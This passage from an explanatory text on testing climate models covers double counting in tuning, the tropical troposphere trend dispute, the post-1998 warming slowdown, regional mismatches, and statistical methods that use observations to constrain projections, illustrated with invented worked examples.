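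### What a model is good for

Every climate model is wrong in many details, so it is more useful to ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose than whether it is true. Steele and Werndl (2013) follow Parker in taking this approach in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*. One of their examples is the hypothesis that a given model can predict the change in average surface temperature over the next fifty years to within 0.5°C, under a given emissions scenario. Evidence can count for or against a hypothesis like this because it specifies a quantity, a period and a tolerable error.

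The purpose also determines which evidence is relevant. Most researchers would accept past temperature changes as a test of the fifty-year claim. Past rainfall would be relevant only if they understood well enough how changes in rainfall and temperature are related.

Matching the observed trend is not always the best test of a projection, even when the trend is known exactly. In an experiment that Abramowitz and colleagues describe, researchers treated one climate model as the real world, chose a subset of the other models that matched its past, and checked how well this subset predicted its future. They then repeated the procedure with other models in the same role. Subsets chosen to match average temperatures from 1956 to 2013 also did well for the rest of the century. When the researchers selected for the temperature trend instead, the better fit to the past did not carry over to the future,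 possibly because a trend over six decades still includes natural fluctuations, which a model can match by luck.

### Using the same record twice

Aerosols cool the climate, but researchers don't know exactly how much, so they often infer the strength of the cooling from the temperature record. The following two models are very simple and use invented numbers, with heating and cooling in watts per square metre (W/m²).

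| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Warming per W/m² of net heating | 0.4°C | 0.8°C |
| Greenhouse heating so far | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Aerosol cooling | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| **Warming so far** | **0.8°C** | **0.8°C** |
| Warming once greenhouse heating reaches 5 W/m² | 1.8°C | 2.8°C |

Both models exactly match a measured warming of 0.8°C because the modeller chose the aerosol cooling to make them match. Their projections differ by 1°C, even if aerosol cooling stays at today's level.

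Many climate scientists object to double counting, which means using the same data to tune a model and then to confirm it, because of cases like this. Steele and Werndl consider a general ban too strict. They argue from Bayesian statistics, in which data support one hypothesis over another if the data are more probable under the first.

Their argument compares two families of equations. In one, a quantity grows in a straight line with time, $y = \alpha t + \beta$. In the other it grows with the square of time, $y = \alpha t^2 + \beta$. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can be 1, 2, 3 or 4, which gives each family 16 members. Tuning means finding the members that fit the data best. To judge the straight-line family $L$ as a whole, a Bayesian averages the probability of the data $E$ over all its members, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand:

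$$P(E \mid L) = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} P(E \mid L_{\alpha,\beta})\,P(L_{\alpha,\beta} \mid L)$$

Suppose the measurements at times 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 5 and 7, measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and all members were equally plausible beforehand. The straight line with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ fits perfectly, while the best member of the other family gives 2, 5 and 10. Averaged over each family's 16 members, the measurements are about 250 times as probable under the straight-line family. A researcher can therefore use the same three measurements to choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and to prefer straight lines over squares.

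A match obtained by tuning is still evidence for a theory, but weaker evidence than a successful prediction. If someone had proposed $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ before seeing the data, the measurements would support that theory about nine times as strongly as they support the straight-line family, because most members of the family fit badly.

The real mistake is to update twice on the same evidence. Steele and Werndl compare it to a detective who suspects a rich lady because of an earring and some hair at the crime scene, then becomes more certain because the earring and hair fit his theory. In the numerical example, a researcher making this mistake would square 250 and claim odds of more than 60,000 to one.

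Steele and Werndl also give a case from climate science. Harvey and Kaufmann compared models with both natural and human influences to models with only human ones, and fitted the strength of aerosol cooling to the same temperature records. All the best-fitting versions included natural influences, so the records favoured that group of models. The records also halved the range of plausible aerosol cooling.

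Models A and B differ, but they fit the record equally well. To choose between them, researchers would need other evidence about how strongly aerosols cool the climate.

This defence of double counting applies only to comparisons between models. A model that beats its rivals may still be wrong if nobody has thought of the right one, and Steele and Werndl accept that strong claims about climate models are often unjustified for this and other reasons. In a later paper, *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (2016), they add that some statistical methods support parts of the rule against double counting. One is cross-validation, in which researchers fit a model to some of the data, test it on the rest, and repeat this with different parts held back.

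### Questions to ask of a consensus

These questions apply to a panel of experts as much as to a set of models:

- What exactly do they agree on? Thirty models may agree that a quantity will fall while their estimates of the fall differ tenfold.
- Would they still agree if the claim were false? If the likely answer is yes, the number of models hardly matters.
- How many separate sources of error are there? Institutions, components and datasets are better things to count than models. With experts, it helps to know what they read and whether they gave their answers before hearing anyone else's. Forecasts of AI progress can share inputs too, as a later section describes.
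- Did anyone leave out results because they looked implausible? The remaining models will agree more closely than they should.
- Which successes did the modellers know about in advance? Nobody could have tuned the climate models of the mid-1980s to Atlantic measurements that began in 2004.
- Is there a reason for the result that someone could check without running the models? For the Atlantic, a laboratory can measure how temperature and salt change the density of seawater.

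## When does a mismatch with measurements count against the models?

Models that agree with one another can still disagree with the measurements. The physicist Richard Feynman held that a theory is wrong if it disagrees with experiment. The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt objects to this rule in a 2013 post on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists. His counterexample is an experiment in which neutrinos, nearly massless particles, seemed to travel faster than light. Physicists kept the theory of relativity, and the experiment turned out to be faulty.

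Schmidt is right, but a modeller could use his argument to excuse almost any failure by blaming the data. To prevent this, researchers need a separate check for each possible explanation, and some of those checks must be able to produce evidence against the models.

### Four explanations and how to check them

Suppose the woman who eats a pastry every morning expected to gain 2.8 kg in 56 days, but the line through her readings rises by only 1 kg. Her scale may be faulty, which she can check by borrowing another. Fluctuations in her weight may have hidden part of the gain, but over 56 days they would typically change the line's rise by only about 0.4 kg, too little to explain a gap of 1.8 kg. She may have skipped the pastry on some mornings, which her bakery receipts would show. If none of these explains the gap, the online calculators probably overstate how much weight a daily pastry adds.

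Climate researchers have the same four explanations to choose from:

| Explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|
| **Measurement error:** the instruments or the corrections to their data are faulty | Compare datasets from different instruments, or from groups that corrected the same raw data differently |
| **Internal variability:** natural fluctuations hid or enlarged the trend | Run one model many times with the same drivers and see how widely its trends scatter |
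| **Wrong drivers:** pollution, volcanoes or sunlight changed differently from what modellers assumed | Repeat the simulation with the corrected history |
| **Wrong model response:** the model reacts too strongly or too weakly to the right drivers | See what remains after the other checks and trace it to a process, such as cloud formation |

Researchers have to make sure they are comparing the same quantity. Schmidt mentions that satellites can't see low clouds hidden beneath higher ones. If researchers compare a satellite's count of low clouds with all the low clouds in a model, the two will differ even if both are correct.

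The effect of a mismatch on the projection depends on its cause. If the measurements are wrong, the projection may be fine. If the drivers used to simulate the past are wrong, the simulation will be inaccurate, but the model may still respond correctly to a future scenario. A natural fluctuation is little evidence about the forced response, although one larger than any the models produce would mean that their ranges are too narrow. An error in the model's response to drivers is the most serious fault because it carries over into the projection.

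### The tropical troposphere

The troposphere is the lowest layer of the atmosphere. In climate models, greenhouse gases warm the tropical troposphere more than the surface, because rising moist air releases heat when its water vapour condenses. Satellites have measured the temperature of this layer since late 1978, using the microwaves that oxygen emits. Early records from satellites and weather balloons instead showed more warming at the surface.

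In 2007 Douglass, Christy, Pearson and Singer concluded that the models and the observations differed by a statistically significant amount. Singer later claimed that this disproved human-caused greenhouse warming. Santer, Thorne and colleagues tested the 2007 conclusion in *Consistency of modelled and observed temperature trends in the tropical troposphere* (2008), with 49 runs of 19 models, all of which Douglass and his co-authors had also used. They found no significant difference between modelled and observed warming of the troposphere.

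The usual consistency test divides the difference between two trends by their combined uncertainty:

$$d = \frac{b_m - b_o}{\sqrt{s_m^2 + s_o^2}}$$

Here $b_m$ and $b_o$ are the modelled and observed trends, and $s_m$ and $s_o$ are their standard errors. If $d$ is above about 2 or below about −2, chance fluctuations are unlikely to explain the difference, and researchers call it significant at the 5% level.

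The result depends heavily on the standard errors, which are large in the tropics. Much of the variation there comes from El Niño, an irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, and its cool counterpart, La Niña. Santer and colleagues illustrate this with five runs of one Japanese model. The runs had identical physics and drivers, but their trends from 1979 to 1999 ranged from 0.042 to 0.371°C per decade. The run with the smallest trend happened to have El Niños near the beginning and middle of the period and a La Niña at the end.

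Because warm months tend to follow warm months, the 252 months of satellite data contain only about as much information as 16 independent ones. Allowing for this makes the standard error of the observed trend more than four times as large.

Douglass and his co-authors left this uncertainty out. They divided the difference by the standard error of the models' average alone, while Santer and colleagues added the error of the observed trend:

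$$d_{\text{Douglass}} = \frac{\bar{b}_m - b_o}{s/\sqrt{n}} \qquad\qquad d_{\text{Santer}} = \frac{\bar{b}_m - b_o}{\sqrt{s^2/n + s_o^2}}$$

In both formulas $\bar{b}_m$ is the average trend of the $n$ models and $s$ is the spread among their trends.

A commuter's bus times can show what is wrong with the Douglass formula. Suppose she has timed 400 journeys, which took 31 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 6 minutes, so the standard error of her average is 0.3 minutes. Today the bus took 36 minutes. That is almost 17 standard errors above the average, but it is an ordinary journey, since many others were also 5 minutes longer or shorter than average. Timing more journeys would shrink the standard error and make today's bus seem even stranger.

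The observed climate record is only one of many that chance could have produced. Santer and colleagues used artificial temperature records to confirm the problem with the Douglass test. They generated all the records with the same random process, so any differences in trend were due to chance. A sound test at the 5% level should give a significant result in about 5% of such cases. The Douglass test did so in 65% of cases with 19 records and in 84% with 100. The corrected test stayed within one or two percentage points of the expected rate.

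Two groups, Remote Sensing Systems (RSS) and the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH), produced the satellite datasets that both teams used. The results for the lower troposphere were:

| Tropics, 1979–1999 | RSS | UAH |
|---|---|---|
| Average model trend (°C per decade) | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| Observed trend (°C per decade) | 0.166 | 0.060 |
| Standard error of the observed trend | 0.132 | 0.138 |
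| Douglass test | 2.25 | 7.16 |
| Santer test | 0.37 | 1.11 |

Including the uncertainty that Douglass and his co-authors left out made two significant differences insignificant. Santer and colleagues also compared each of the 49 runs with the satellite data. At the 5% level, none differed significantly from RSS, and only one differed significantly from UAH.

The record was too short for the test to detect anything but an enormous error. With standard errors this large, models that warmed by 0.4°C per decade, more than twice the RSS trend, would also have passed, so passing doesn't mean the models were right.

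A more demanding test uses the difference between surface and tropospheric warming, which also tests the disputed prediction directly. El Niño warms both, so subtracting one from the other removes much of its effect and reduces the standard error to 0.04°C per decade or less. The models passed with RSS data for all four surface datasets that Santer and colleagues tried, with differences of 0.12 to 0.75 standard errors, but failed all four with UAH data, where the differences were 2.68 to 3.52 standard errors. Whether the models had a fault therefore depended on which satellite dataset was more accurate.

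Santer and colleagues could not determine whether the RSS or UAH satellite record was more accurate, but they gave several reasons to favour RSS. Records from two other satellite groups and the newer balloon datasets agreed better with it. Every dataset showed extra warming aloft from month to month and year to year, but in the UAH data this disappeared over decades, and nobody had identified a physical reason for that. They also mention that RSS fits the theory better, but this is a weak reason to choose a dataset for testing that same theory.

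Corrections to the data mattered as much as the statistics. RSS had recently changed how it adjusted for differences between satellites, which raised its tropical trend by more than 25%. A balloon dataset from Vienna showed little warming in one version and strong warming in two later ones. Douglass and his co-authors had presented only the first.

The test became better at detecting errors as the record grew from 21 years in 1999 to 36 in 2014, because the standard error shrinks quickly with the length of the record. If the gap between the models and UAH had stayed the same, the Santer test statistic would have risen from 1.11 to about 2.4.

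The mismatch persisted even after another revision raised the RSS trend by 37%. Climate Audit's *Reconciling Model-Observation Reconciliations* (2017), a post on a blog critical of climate modelling, puts the models' median trend for the global troposphere at 0.28°C per decade, compared with 0.13 for UAH and 0.19 for the revised RSS data. Only two of 102 simulated trends were smaller than the RSS trend. Comparing observations with individual runs avoids the Douglass error because each run contains its own natural fluctuations. But it can't show whether a mismatch comes from wrong drivers or a wrong response to them, and related models don't count as independent evidence.

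RealClimate (2016) criticised graphs that made the gap between models and satellites look larger than it was. It objected to the choice of baseline, to inconsistent smoothing and to the omission of some of the uncertainty in both the models and the satellite data. The first two affect only how the graphs look, since a different baseline doesn't change a trend. The missing uncertainty matters more because it affects whether the difference is significant.

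In 2021 Eyring and colleagues concluded, with medium confidence, that both the older and the newer models overestimated warming in the upper tropical troposphere from 1979 to 2014 by at least 0.1°C per decade. They attributed part of the excess to how the tropical sea surface warms in the models. Douglass and his co-authors used an invalid test, but later evidence supports a narrower version of their conclusion. That evidence does not support Singer's claim, because a model can overestimate warming at one height and still correctly show that greenhouse gases cause warming.

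### The slowdown after 1998

In 2007 the IPCC projected that the Earth's surface would warm by about 0.2°C per decade over the next two decades. The measured warming after 1998 was slower, and critics took this as evidence that the models were too sensitive to greenhouse gases. Natural fluctuations explained much of the gap, as an earlier section described, but researchers also found problems with the way models and measurements were compared, with the measurements themselves, and with the climate drivers assumed in the models.

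Part of the mismatch came from comparing different quantities. Modellers usually reported air temperature for the whole planet. The main British dataset, HadCRUT4, had gaps, including much of the rapidly warming Arctic, and it used water temperature at sea. Skeptical Science's *Climate models are even more accurate than you thought* describes a study that corrected for both differences over a longer period, 1975–2014:

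| Warming of the surface, 1975–2014 | °C per decade |
|---|---|
| Models, air temperature over the whole planet | 0.226 |
| Models, only where HadCRUT4 has data | 0.212 |
| Models, also using water temperature at sea | 0.196 |
| HadCRUT4 observations | 0.170 |

The gap shrank by more than half, from 0.056 to 0.026°C per decade, without any change to the models or the measurements. Because these figures cover four decades, they show how much an unequal comparison can affect the gap, but not how much of the slowdown it explains.

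The sea temperature record also had a fault. Ships often measure water that has warmed inside the vessel, so their readings are slightly higher than those from buoys. As buoys became more common, the average reading fell even where the ocean had not cooled. Suppose that buoys read 0.1°C lower than ships and that their share of the readings rises from 10% to 50% in 15 years. The average then falls by 0.04°C, a false cooling of almost 0.03°C per decade. This is small compared with a century of warming, but it can noticeably change a weak trend over 15 years.

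Modellers had also assumed the wrong drivers. Skeptical Science cites work by Schmidt and others showing that less solar energy reached the surface than the simulations assumed, partly because the Sun's activity changed.

The choice of start date made the slowdown look larger, since 1998 began with one of the strongest El Niños on record.

Researchers could test whether these explanations were merely excuses. If a natural fluctuation had hidden the forced warming, fast warming should have returned when the fluctuation ended, and it did. The gap should have kept widening if the models had been far too sensitive.

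### The tropical Pacific

Winds along the equator normally push warm surface water towards Indonesia, while cold water rises off South America. The western Pacific is therefore warmer than the eastern. These winds are part of the Walker circulation, a loop of air that rises in the west and sinks in the east.

Shaw, Arias and colleagues (2024) report in *Regional climate change* that the temperature difference between west and east has grown in recent decades and that the Walker circulation has strengthened. In the models, both weakened over the same period and continue to weaken in projections.

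Natural variability could explain the trend since about 1980 if the real Pacific fluctuates more from decade to decade than the models can reproduce. However, the temperature difference has also grown over longer periods of up to a century, by an amount essentially outside the range of individual model runs. If that growth is also natural, the models greatly underestimate natural variability, which would itself be a fault.

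Researchers have also proposed several causes that the models may represent badly, including aerosols, warming in the Indian and Atlantic Oceans, and cooling in the Southern Ocean. Another is the ocean thermostat. The cold water that rises in the eastern Pacific has not been at the surface recently, so it has not yet warmed much and keeps the east cool. This effect may fade once the deeper water warms too.

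Researchers can help locate the error by forcing the sea surface in a model to follow observed temperatures. The model can then reproduce regional changes that it misses when it runs freely. Its atmosphere therefore seems to respond reasonably well to the right ocean temperatures, and the main fault is probably in how the model produces them.

Whether the projection is wrong depends on which explanation is correct. If the trend is a natural fluctuation, it should eventually reverse. If it is due to the ocean thermostat, the models may be right about the distant future but wrong about the next few decades. If the models have the long-term response wrong, their projections for the Pacific could have the wrong sign, with consequences for rainfall in many countries. Global projections could change too, because the pattern of warming affects clouds and therefore how much the planet warms.

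This mismatch counts more heavily against the models than the one in the Atlantic overturning circulation, where researchers still dispute whether the circulation has strengthened or weakened over the long term.

The same problem may affect projections of rainfall in East Africa. In most models, the rainy season from March to May becomes wetter. Measured rainfall instead declined for several decades, and very few model runs reproduced this. Rainfall has since recovered, and Shaw and colleagues report that the trend from 1983 to 2021 is slightly upward in some datasets and close to zero in others. The longer record removed most of the conflict between models and measurements over the direction of change. However, the models still failed to produce a dry period as severe as the real one, so people in the region can't rely on them to show how dry the coming decades might be.

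### A growing list of regional mismatches

Shaw and colleagues describe similar problems in many other regions:

| Region and quantity | Observed | In the models |
|---|---|---|
| Summer rain in central-north India since the 1950s | Decrease | Increase |
| Summer rain in southeastern South America | Increase | Smaller increase |
| Winter jet stream over the North Atlantic, 1951–2020 | Strengthening | Not well reproduced |
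| Extreme heat in western Europe | Rapid increase | Slower increase |
| Surface of the Southern Ocean | Cooling | Warming |
| Storm tracks of the Southern Hemisphere | Strengthening | Two to four times weaker strengthening |

The models have also had clear successes. They correctly projected that land would warm faster than the ocean, that the Arctic would warm especially fast and that heavy rainfall would increase. The newest generation of models also reproduces the weakening of the Northern Hemisphere's summer jet stream well, which only a few models of the previous generation did. *Predicting climate change*, by Shaw, Kang and colleagues, attributes more than half of the weakening to aerosols.

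The mismatches do not all have the same cause. For India, Shaw and colleagues report that natural fluctuations can explain the difference, and aerosols may contribute. Measurements of the southern storm tracks are too uncertain to show exactly how far off the models are. For western Europe, researchers have traced the error to changes in atmospheric circulation that the models miss.

Drivers are difficult to rule out as the cause of a mismatch because aerosols have strong regional effects and their history is uncertain. Changes in aerosols can also differ by up to a factor of four between future scenarios. Many models also leave out processes that matter regionally, such as irrigation and changes in meltwater from Antarctica.

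Shaw and Kang (2026), in *Understanding regional discrepancies using the climate model hierarchy*, write that mismatches are accumulating, especially at regional scales. As the planet warms and records get longer, more regional trends stand out from the noise, so researchers can detect errors the models already had. More mismatches therefore don't necessarily mean that the models are getting worse.

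The number of mismatches on the list is hard to interpret. If researchers compared 100 independent regional trends with perfect models, about five would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. Reviewers also have more reason to list failures than to count every success. Moreover, the regional trends are not independent. Errors in the Pacific and the Southern Ocean affect the weather far away, so one fault could cause several mismatches. A better measure would be the share of all tested trends that fail, with related failures grouped together.

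The consistency test can also mislead because researchers often estimate natural variability from models, which may have the wrong balance between predictable and random changes. Shaw and colleagues describe evidence from forecasts for the Atlantic region, in which modellers run the same forecast many times and average the results. This average sometimes matches the real weather better than it matches a single run of the same model. A model should be best at predicting its own runs, so this suggests that the predictable part of the atmosphere's behaviour is too weak in the models, by a factor of two or more in this region. If the models' response to greenhouse gases is also too weak, regional changes could fall well outside the projected range.

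### False alarms and missed changes

Most of the tests described so far used the 5% level, which makes false alarms rare but misses many real changes. Knutson, Camargo and colleagues, in *Tropical Cyclones and Climate Change Assessment* (2019), therefore graded the evidence on tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, by two separate standards.

The stricter standard was meant to avoid false alarms (type I errors). Under it, the eleven authors accepted a change as detectable only if natural variability was highly unlikely to have caused it, typically with a probability below 5%. They also preferred that several studies support the finding. The looser standard was meant to avoid missed changes (type II errors). It required only that the balance of evidence favour a claim, with a probability above 50%, and it allowed a significance level of 10%. For each change, the authors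 judged separately whether it was detectable and whether human activity had contributed to it.

| Change | Stricter standard | Looser standard: detectable | Looser standard: human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storms in the northwest Pacific peak closer to the pole | Low to medium confidence that it is detectable, low confidence in a human contribution | 11 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Larger share of storms in the two strongest categories | No confident detection of human influence | 11 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
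| Storms worldwide move more slowly than in 1949 | Low confidence in both | 8 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Active 2014 season near Hawaii | Not detectable | 0 of 11 | 6 of 11 |
| Fewer hurricanes reach the US coast | No detectable human influence | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 |

For the stricter standard, the table gives the view of most of the authors. Even under the looser standard, none of them found a detectable decline in hurricanes reaching the United States, and only one thought that human activity had probably slowed the storms down.

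No author saw a detectable increase in storms near Hawaii, but six thought human activity had contributed to the active 2014 season. They relied on simulations in which greenhouse gases and other human influences made such storms more frequent. Knutson and colleagues call this attribution without detection and say such claims usually deserve relatively low confidence. The reasoning resembles the case for a weakening Atlantic circulation, in which a causal argument supports a change that the record is too short to confirm.

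Failing to detect a human influence is weak evidence against it if researchers could not have expected to detect it yet. Knutson and colleagues cite an estimate that if Atlantic hurricanes in the two strongest categories became 10% more frequent every decade, the increase would take about six decades to detect. Aerosols may also have offset much of the effect of greenhouse gases on storm intensity so far.

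Knutson and colleagues warn that claims supported by the looser standard could easily be false alarms and that later assessments may overturn them. ScienceBrief's later review, *Climate change is probably increasing the intensity of tropical cyclones*, states a balance-of-evidence conclusion in its title. It also notes that century-long records of storms reaching land in the United States, Japan and northeast Australia show decreases or little change.

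The right standard depends on the costs of the two errors. If $p$ is the probability that a change is real, acting on it has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{missed}}}$$

where $C_{\text{false}}$ is the cost of acting on a false alarm and $C_{\text{missed}}$ is the cost of failing to act on a real change. Suppose a town would waste €1 million by raising a sea wall unnecessarily, but would lose €9 million more than the wall costs if it wrongly did nothing. It should build as soon as the chance of stronger storms exceeds 10%. If the two costs were equal, the threshold would be 50%, as in the looser standard. The 5% significance level doesn't fit into this formula, because it is the chance of seeing such data if nothing has changed, not the chance that nothing has changed.

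Tests of climate models also require a choice of default assumption. In the dispute over the tropical troposphere, both teams assumed that the models agreed with the satellites unless the data showed otherwise, so large uncertainties made the models harder to reject. The Santer test gave 1.11 for the UAH data, far below the usual threshold of 2. But someone who trusted those data and had no prior opinion about the models would infer from that result a roughly 85% chance that the models warmed the tropical troposphere too fast. With the RSS data, the chance would be about 65%. Neither result rejects the models at the 5% level, but a planner who needs the best available estimate might want to lower the projected warming somewhat.

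## How can disputed measurements be used to correct a projection?

How far the planner should lower the projected warming depends on how precise the projection and the measurements are. Climate scientists use the term "observational constraint" for a method that uses measurements to narrow or shift a projection. The simplest such method treats the projection and the measurement as two uncertain estimates of the same quantity and averages them, giving more weight to the more precise estimate.

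### Combining a projection with a measurement

Suppose models project that an ocean current will weaken by 30 ± 10% by 2100, where the number after ± is one standard deviation. The measured trend, carried forward to 2100, implies a weakening of 10 ± 20%. A Bayesian calls the projection the prior and updates it with the measurement to get the posterior. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, the posterior has the mean and standard deviation

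$$\mu_{\text{post}} = \frac{\mu/\sigma^2 + y/s^2}{1/\sigma^2 + 1/s^2} \qquad\qquad \sigma_{\text{post}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\sigma^2 + 1/s^2}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the projection and its error, and $y$ and $s$ are the measurement and its error. The measurement's error is twice as large as the projection's, so it gets a quarter of the projection's weight. The result is (4 × 30 + 10) / 5, or 26%, with an error of 9 percentage points.

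If the researchers who produced the record claim an error of 5 instead of 20, the same two numbers give 14 ± 4.5%.

| Claimed error of the measurement | Corrected projection (%) |
|---|---|
| 40 | 29 ± 10 |
| 20 | 26 ± 9 |
| 10 | 20 ± 7 |
| 5 | 14 ± 4.5 |

Every row uses the same models and measured trend, so the projections differ only because the claimed error of the record differs. Disagreement about a record's error bars therefore leads to disagreement about the projection.

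This error has to include everything that could make the measured trend differ from the forced trend: faulty instruments, faulty corrections and internal variability. Ribes, Qasmi and Gillett (2021) report in *Making climate projections conditional on historical observations* that the Earth's surface warmed by 0.32 ± 0.01°C per decade from 2010 to 2019, with an error that covers only the measurements. They estimate that the forced part was 0.25 ± 0.05°C per decade and that natural fluctuations, including a strong El Niño in 2016, added the rest. A forecaster who used the measured trend with an error of only 0.01°C per decade would have projected this temporary boost decades into the future.

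The error of the combined result depends only on the two claimed errors, so it does not grow when the two estimates contradict each other. Suppose the measurement implied that the current will strengthen by 10 ± 5%. The formula would then give a strengthening of 2 ± 4.5%, which looks as precise as before, although the two estimates are 3.6 combined standard errors apart. At least one of the claimed errors must be too small, but the combined result does not show this. Researchers should therefore run the consistency test before combining the estimates.

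The example skipped the hardest step, which is to carry a measurement of the past forward to 2100. Four methods do this, and each depends on a different assumption:

| Method | What researchers have to assume |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint scaling | A model that is wrong by some factor in the past will be wrong by the same factor in the future |
| Weighting by skill and independence | Models that match today's climate well are better guides to the future |
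| Emergent constraints | A relation between present and future that appears across models also holds in reality |
| Bayesian updating of the ensemble | Past and future warming go together in reality as they do across the models |

### Scaling the fingerprints

A fingerprint is the pattern of change over time and space that a model produces in response to one driver, such as greenhouse gases. Researchers start with a fingerprint for each driver, the measured record and an estimate of natural fluctuations. They then look for the combination of fingerprints that best matches the record:

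$$y = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is the record, each $x$ is a fingerprint, and $\varepsilon$ stands for natural fluctuations and measurement error. Each $\beta$ is a scaling factor, the number by which researchers multiply the modelled change to match the measured one. They then multiply the model's future response to the same driver by the same factor.

With a single driver, one factor scales the model's warming to fit the measurements. Suppose a model has warmed by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8°C after one, two, three and four decades, while the measured values are 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6°C. The best-fitting factor is the sum of the products of each modelled and measured pair, divided by the sum of the squared model values, which gives 0.96 / 1.2 = 0.8. If the model projects 3°C of further warming, the corrected projection is 2.4°C. If the factor has a standard error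 of 0.1, the corrected projection has a standard error of 0.3°C.

*Quantifying the uncertainty in forecasts of anthropogenic climate change* (Allen, Stott and colleagues, 2000) was among the first papers to use measurements to constrain projections. *Estimates of Uncertainty in Predictions of Global Mean Surface Temperature* (Kettleborough, Booth and colleagues, 2007) used fingerprints to estimate the errors in simulated 20th-century warming and applied those errors to projections of future warming.

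When there are two drivers, the regression has to separate their effects, which can be difficult. Suppose a model attributes 1.5°C of past warming to greenhouse gases and 0.5°C of past cooling to aerosols, and the measured warming is 1.0°C. The model projects 4.0°C of future warming from greenhouse gases and only 0.2°C of future cooling from aerosols, because the air becomes cleaner.

| Factor for greenhouse gases | Factor for aerosols | Past warming (°C) | Future warming (°C) |
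|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

All three pairs of factors match the total. Researchers can use temperature data to choose between them only because aerosols cool some regions more than others and because emissions of aerosols and greenhouse gases rose at different times.

The observed temperature record only partly separates greenhouse warming from the cooling caused by other human influences, mainly aerosols. Ribes and colleagues estimate that by 2010–2019 greenhouse gases had warmed the planet by 1.42 ± 0.31°C and the other human influences had cooled it by 0.39 ± 0.27°C (90% ranges). The net warming of 1.03 ± 0.15°C is much more certain than either part, because an overestimate of the warming goes with an overestimate of the cooling, and the two errors partly cancel.

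Fingerprint scaling corrects the size of the response but takes its shape from the models, which is its weak point. Ribes and colleagues object that most studies of this kind ignore the uncertainty in that shape. If the real climate becomes more sensitive as it warms and the model's does not, a scaling factor estimated from past observations will be too small for the future.

The correction was modest for a long time. Hawkins's *Constraining projections with observations* describes a 2013 study he wrote with Peter Stott and others. The constrained projection in that study was slightly lower than the raw one, mainly because the most sensitive models fitted past warming poorly.

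The method fails for the Atlantic circulation. The newer models and the measurements give opposite signs for the change between 1957 and 1992, so a single scaling factor would be negative and would turn the projected weakening into a strengthening. That result isn't credible. A negative factor is a sign that the model has the wrong drivers, response or fluctuations, and scaling can't correct any of these.

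### Weighting models by skill and independence

Most ensembles weight all models equally. In *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017) call this "model democracy" and argue that it is sometimes indefensible. Some models have almost no September sea ice in the Arctic today, and others have more in 2100 than the real Arctic has now, so neither kind can be used to predict when the real ice will disappear.

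Their method needs two sets of distances. The distance $D_i$ measures how far model $i$ is from the observations, and $S_{ij}$ measures how far it is from model $j$. Both are typical differences (root-mean-square differences) in quantities that matter for the projection. The weight of model $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-D_i^2/\sigma_D^2}}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{-S_{ij}^2/\sigma_S^2}}$$

Researchers then divide each weight by the sum of all the weights so that they add up to one. The numerator shrinks quickly as a model's distance from the observations grows. The denominator is roughly the number of copies of the model in the ensemble. It is about 1 for a model unlike any other and 2 for each of two identical models, so each of the two gets half the weight it would have alone. The constant $\sigma_D$ sets how strictly the method treats poor skill, and $\sigma_S$ sets how close two models must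 be to count as near-copies.

Take four invented models, of which A and B are identical and the others are unlike any other:

| Model | Distance from observations ($D/\sigma_D$) | Copies | Final weight | Projected decline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 0.23 | 20 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 0.23 | 20 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 50 |
| D | 1.5 | 1 | 0.06 | 80 |

The plain average is 42.5% and the weighted average is 38%. In the weighted average, model C counts twice as much as A or B, and model D hardly counts.

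Knutti and colleagues applied the method to Arctic sea ice in September under a moderate-emissions scenario. They compared the models with observations of the average ice extent, its trend, monthly temperatures and how much those temperatures vary from year to year. The unweighted projections covered almost every outcome, but the weighted average projected a nearly ice-free September by 2100, with a range from zero to about 4 million square kilometres.

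The weak point is the choice of quantities to compare, because researchers must judge which features of today's climate matter for the future. A bad choice can favour models that match observations by chance. The IPCC based the Arctic sea ice projections in its 2013 report on five selected models, and later work showed that internal variability had contaminated the selection. A model whose ice happened to shrink quickly for natural reasons could appear accurate. Knutti and colleagues warn that weights based only on the observed ice trend may exaggerate the forced decline for the same reason.

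They therefore ask researchers to publish the unweighted results as well, to explain why the chosen quantities matter, and to repeat the calculation with other quantities, periods and datasets. If the results change much, the weights are too strong. They consider equal weights safest when nobody knows which quantities matter. The method also can't correct a fault that all the models share, since a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest model projections.

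*Climate Model Projections of 21st Century Global Warming Constrained Using the Observed Warming Trend* (Liang, Gillett and Monahan, 2020) gave more weight to models whose simulated warming from 1970 to 2014 was more realistic and more independent of other models. This substantially lowered the upper end of the projected range in every scenario but hardly changed the average or the lower end.

### Emergent constraints

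Every spring, snow melts and exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight and warms further. The same feedback operates as the climate warms over decades. Researchers can measure the seasonal feedback every year, but most of the long-term feedback is still in the future. If the models with a strong spring feedback are the same ones that have a strong feedback over a century, the spring measurement can help researchers estimate the long-term feedback. Hall and Qu used the seasonal cycle this way in a 2006 paper, which Knutti and colleagues cite as an example.

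Relations like this are called emergent constraints because they emerge from a set of models and no modeller built them in. The inputs are a measurable quantity $x$ and a future change $z$ from every model, together with a real measurement of $x$. Researchers fit a line through the models, $z = a + bx$, and read off the future change at the measured value. The error of the result has two parts, one from the measurement and one from the scatter of the models around the line:

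$$\sigma_z = \sqrt{b^2 s_x^2 + s_{\text{scatter}}^2}$$

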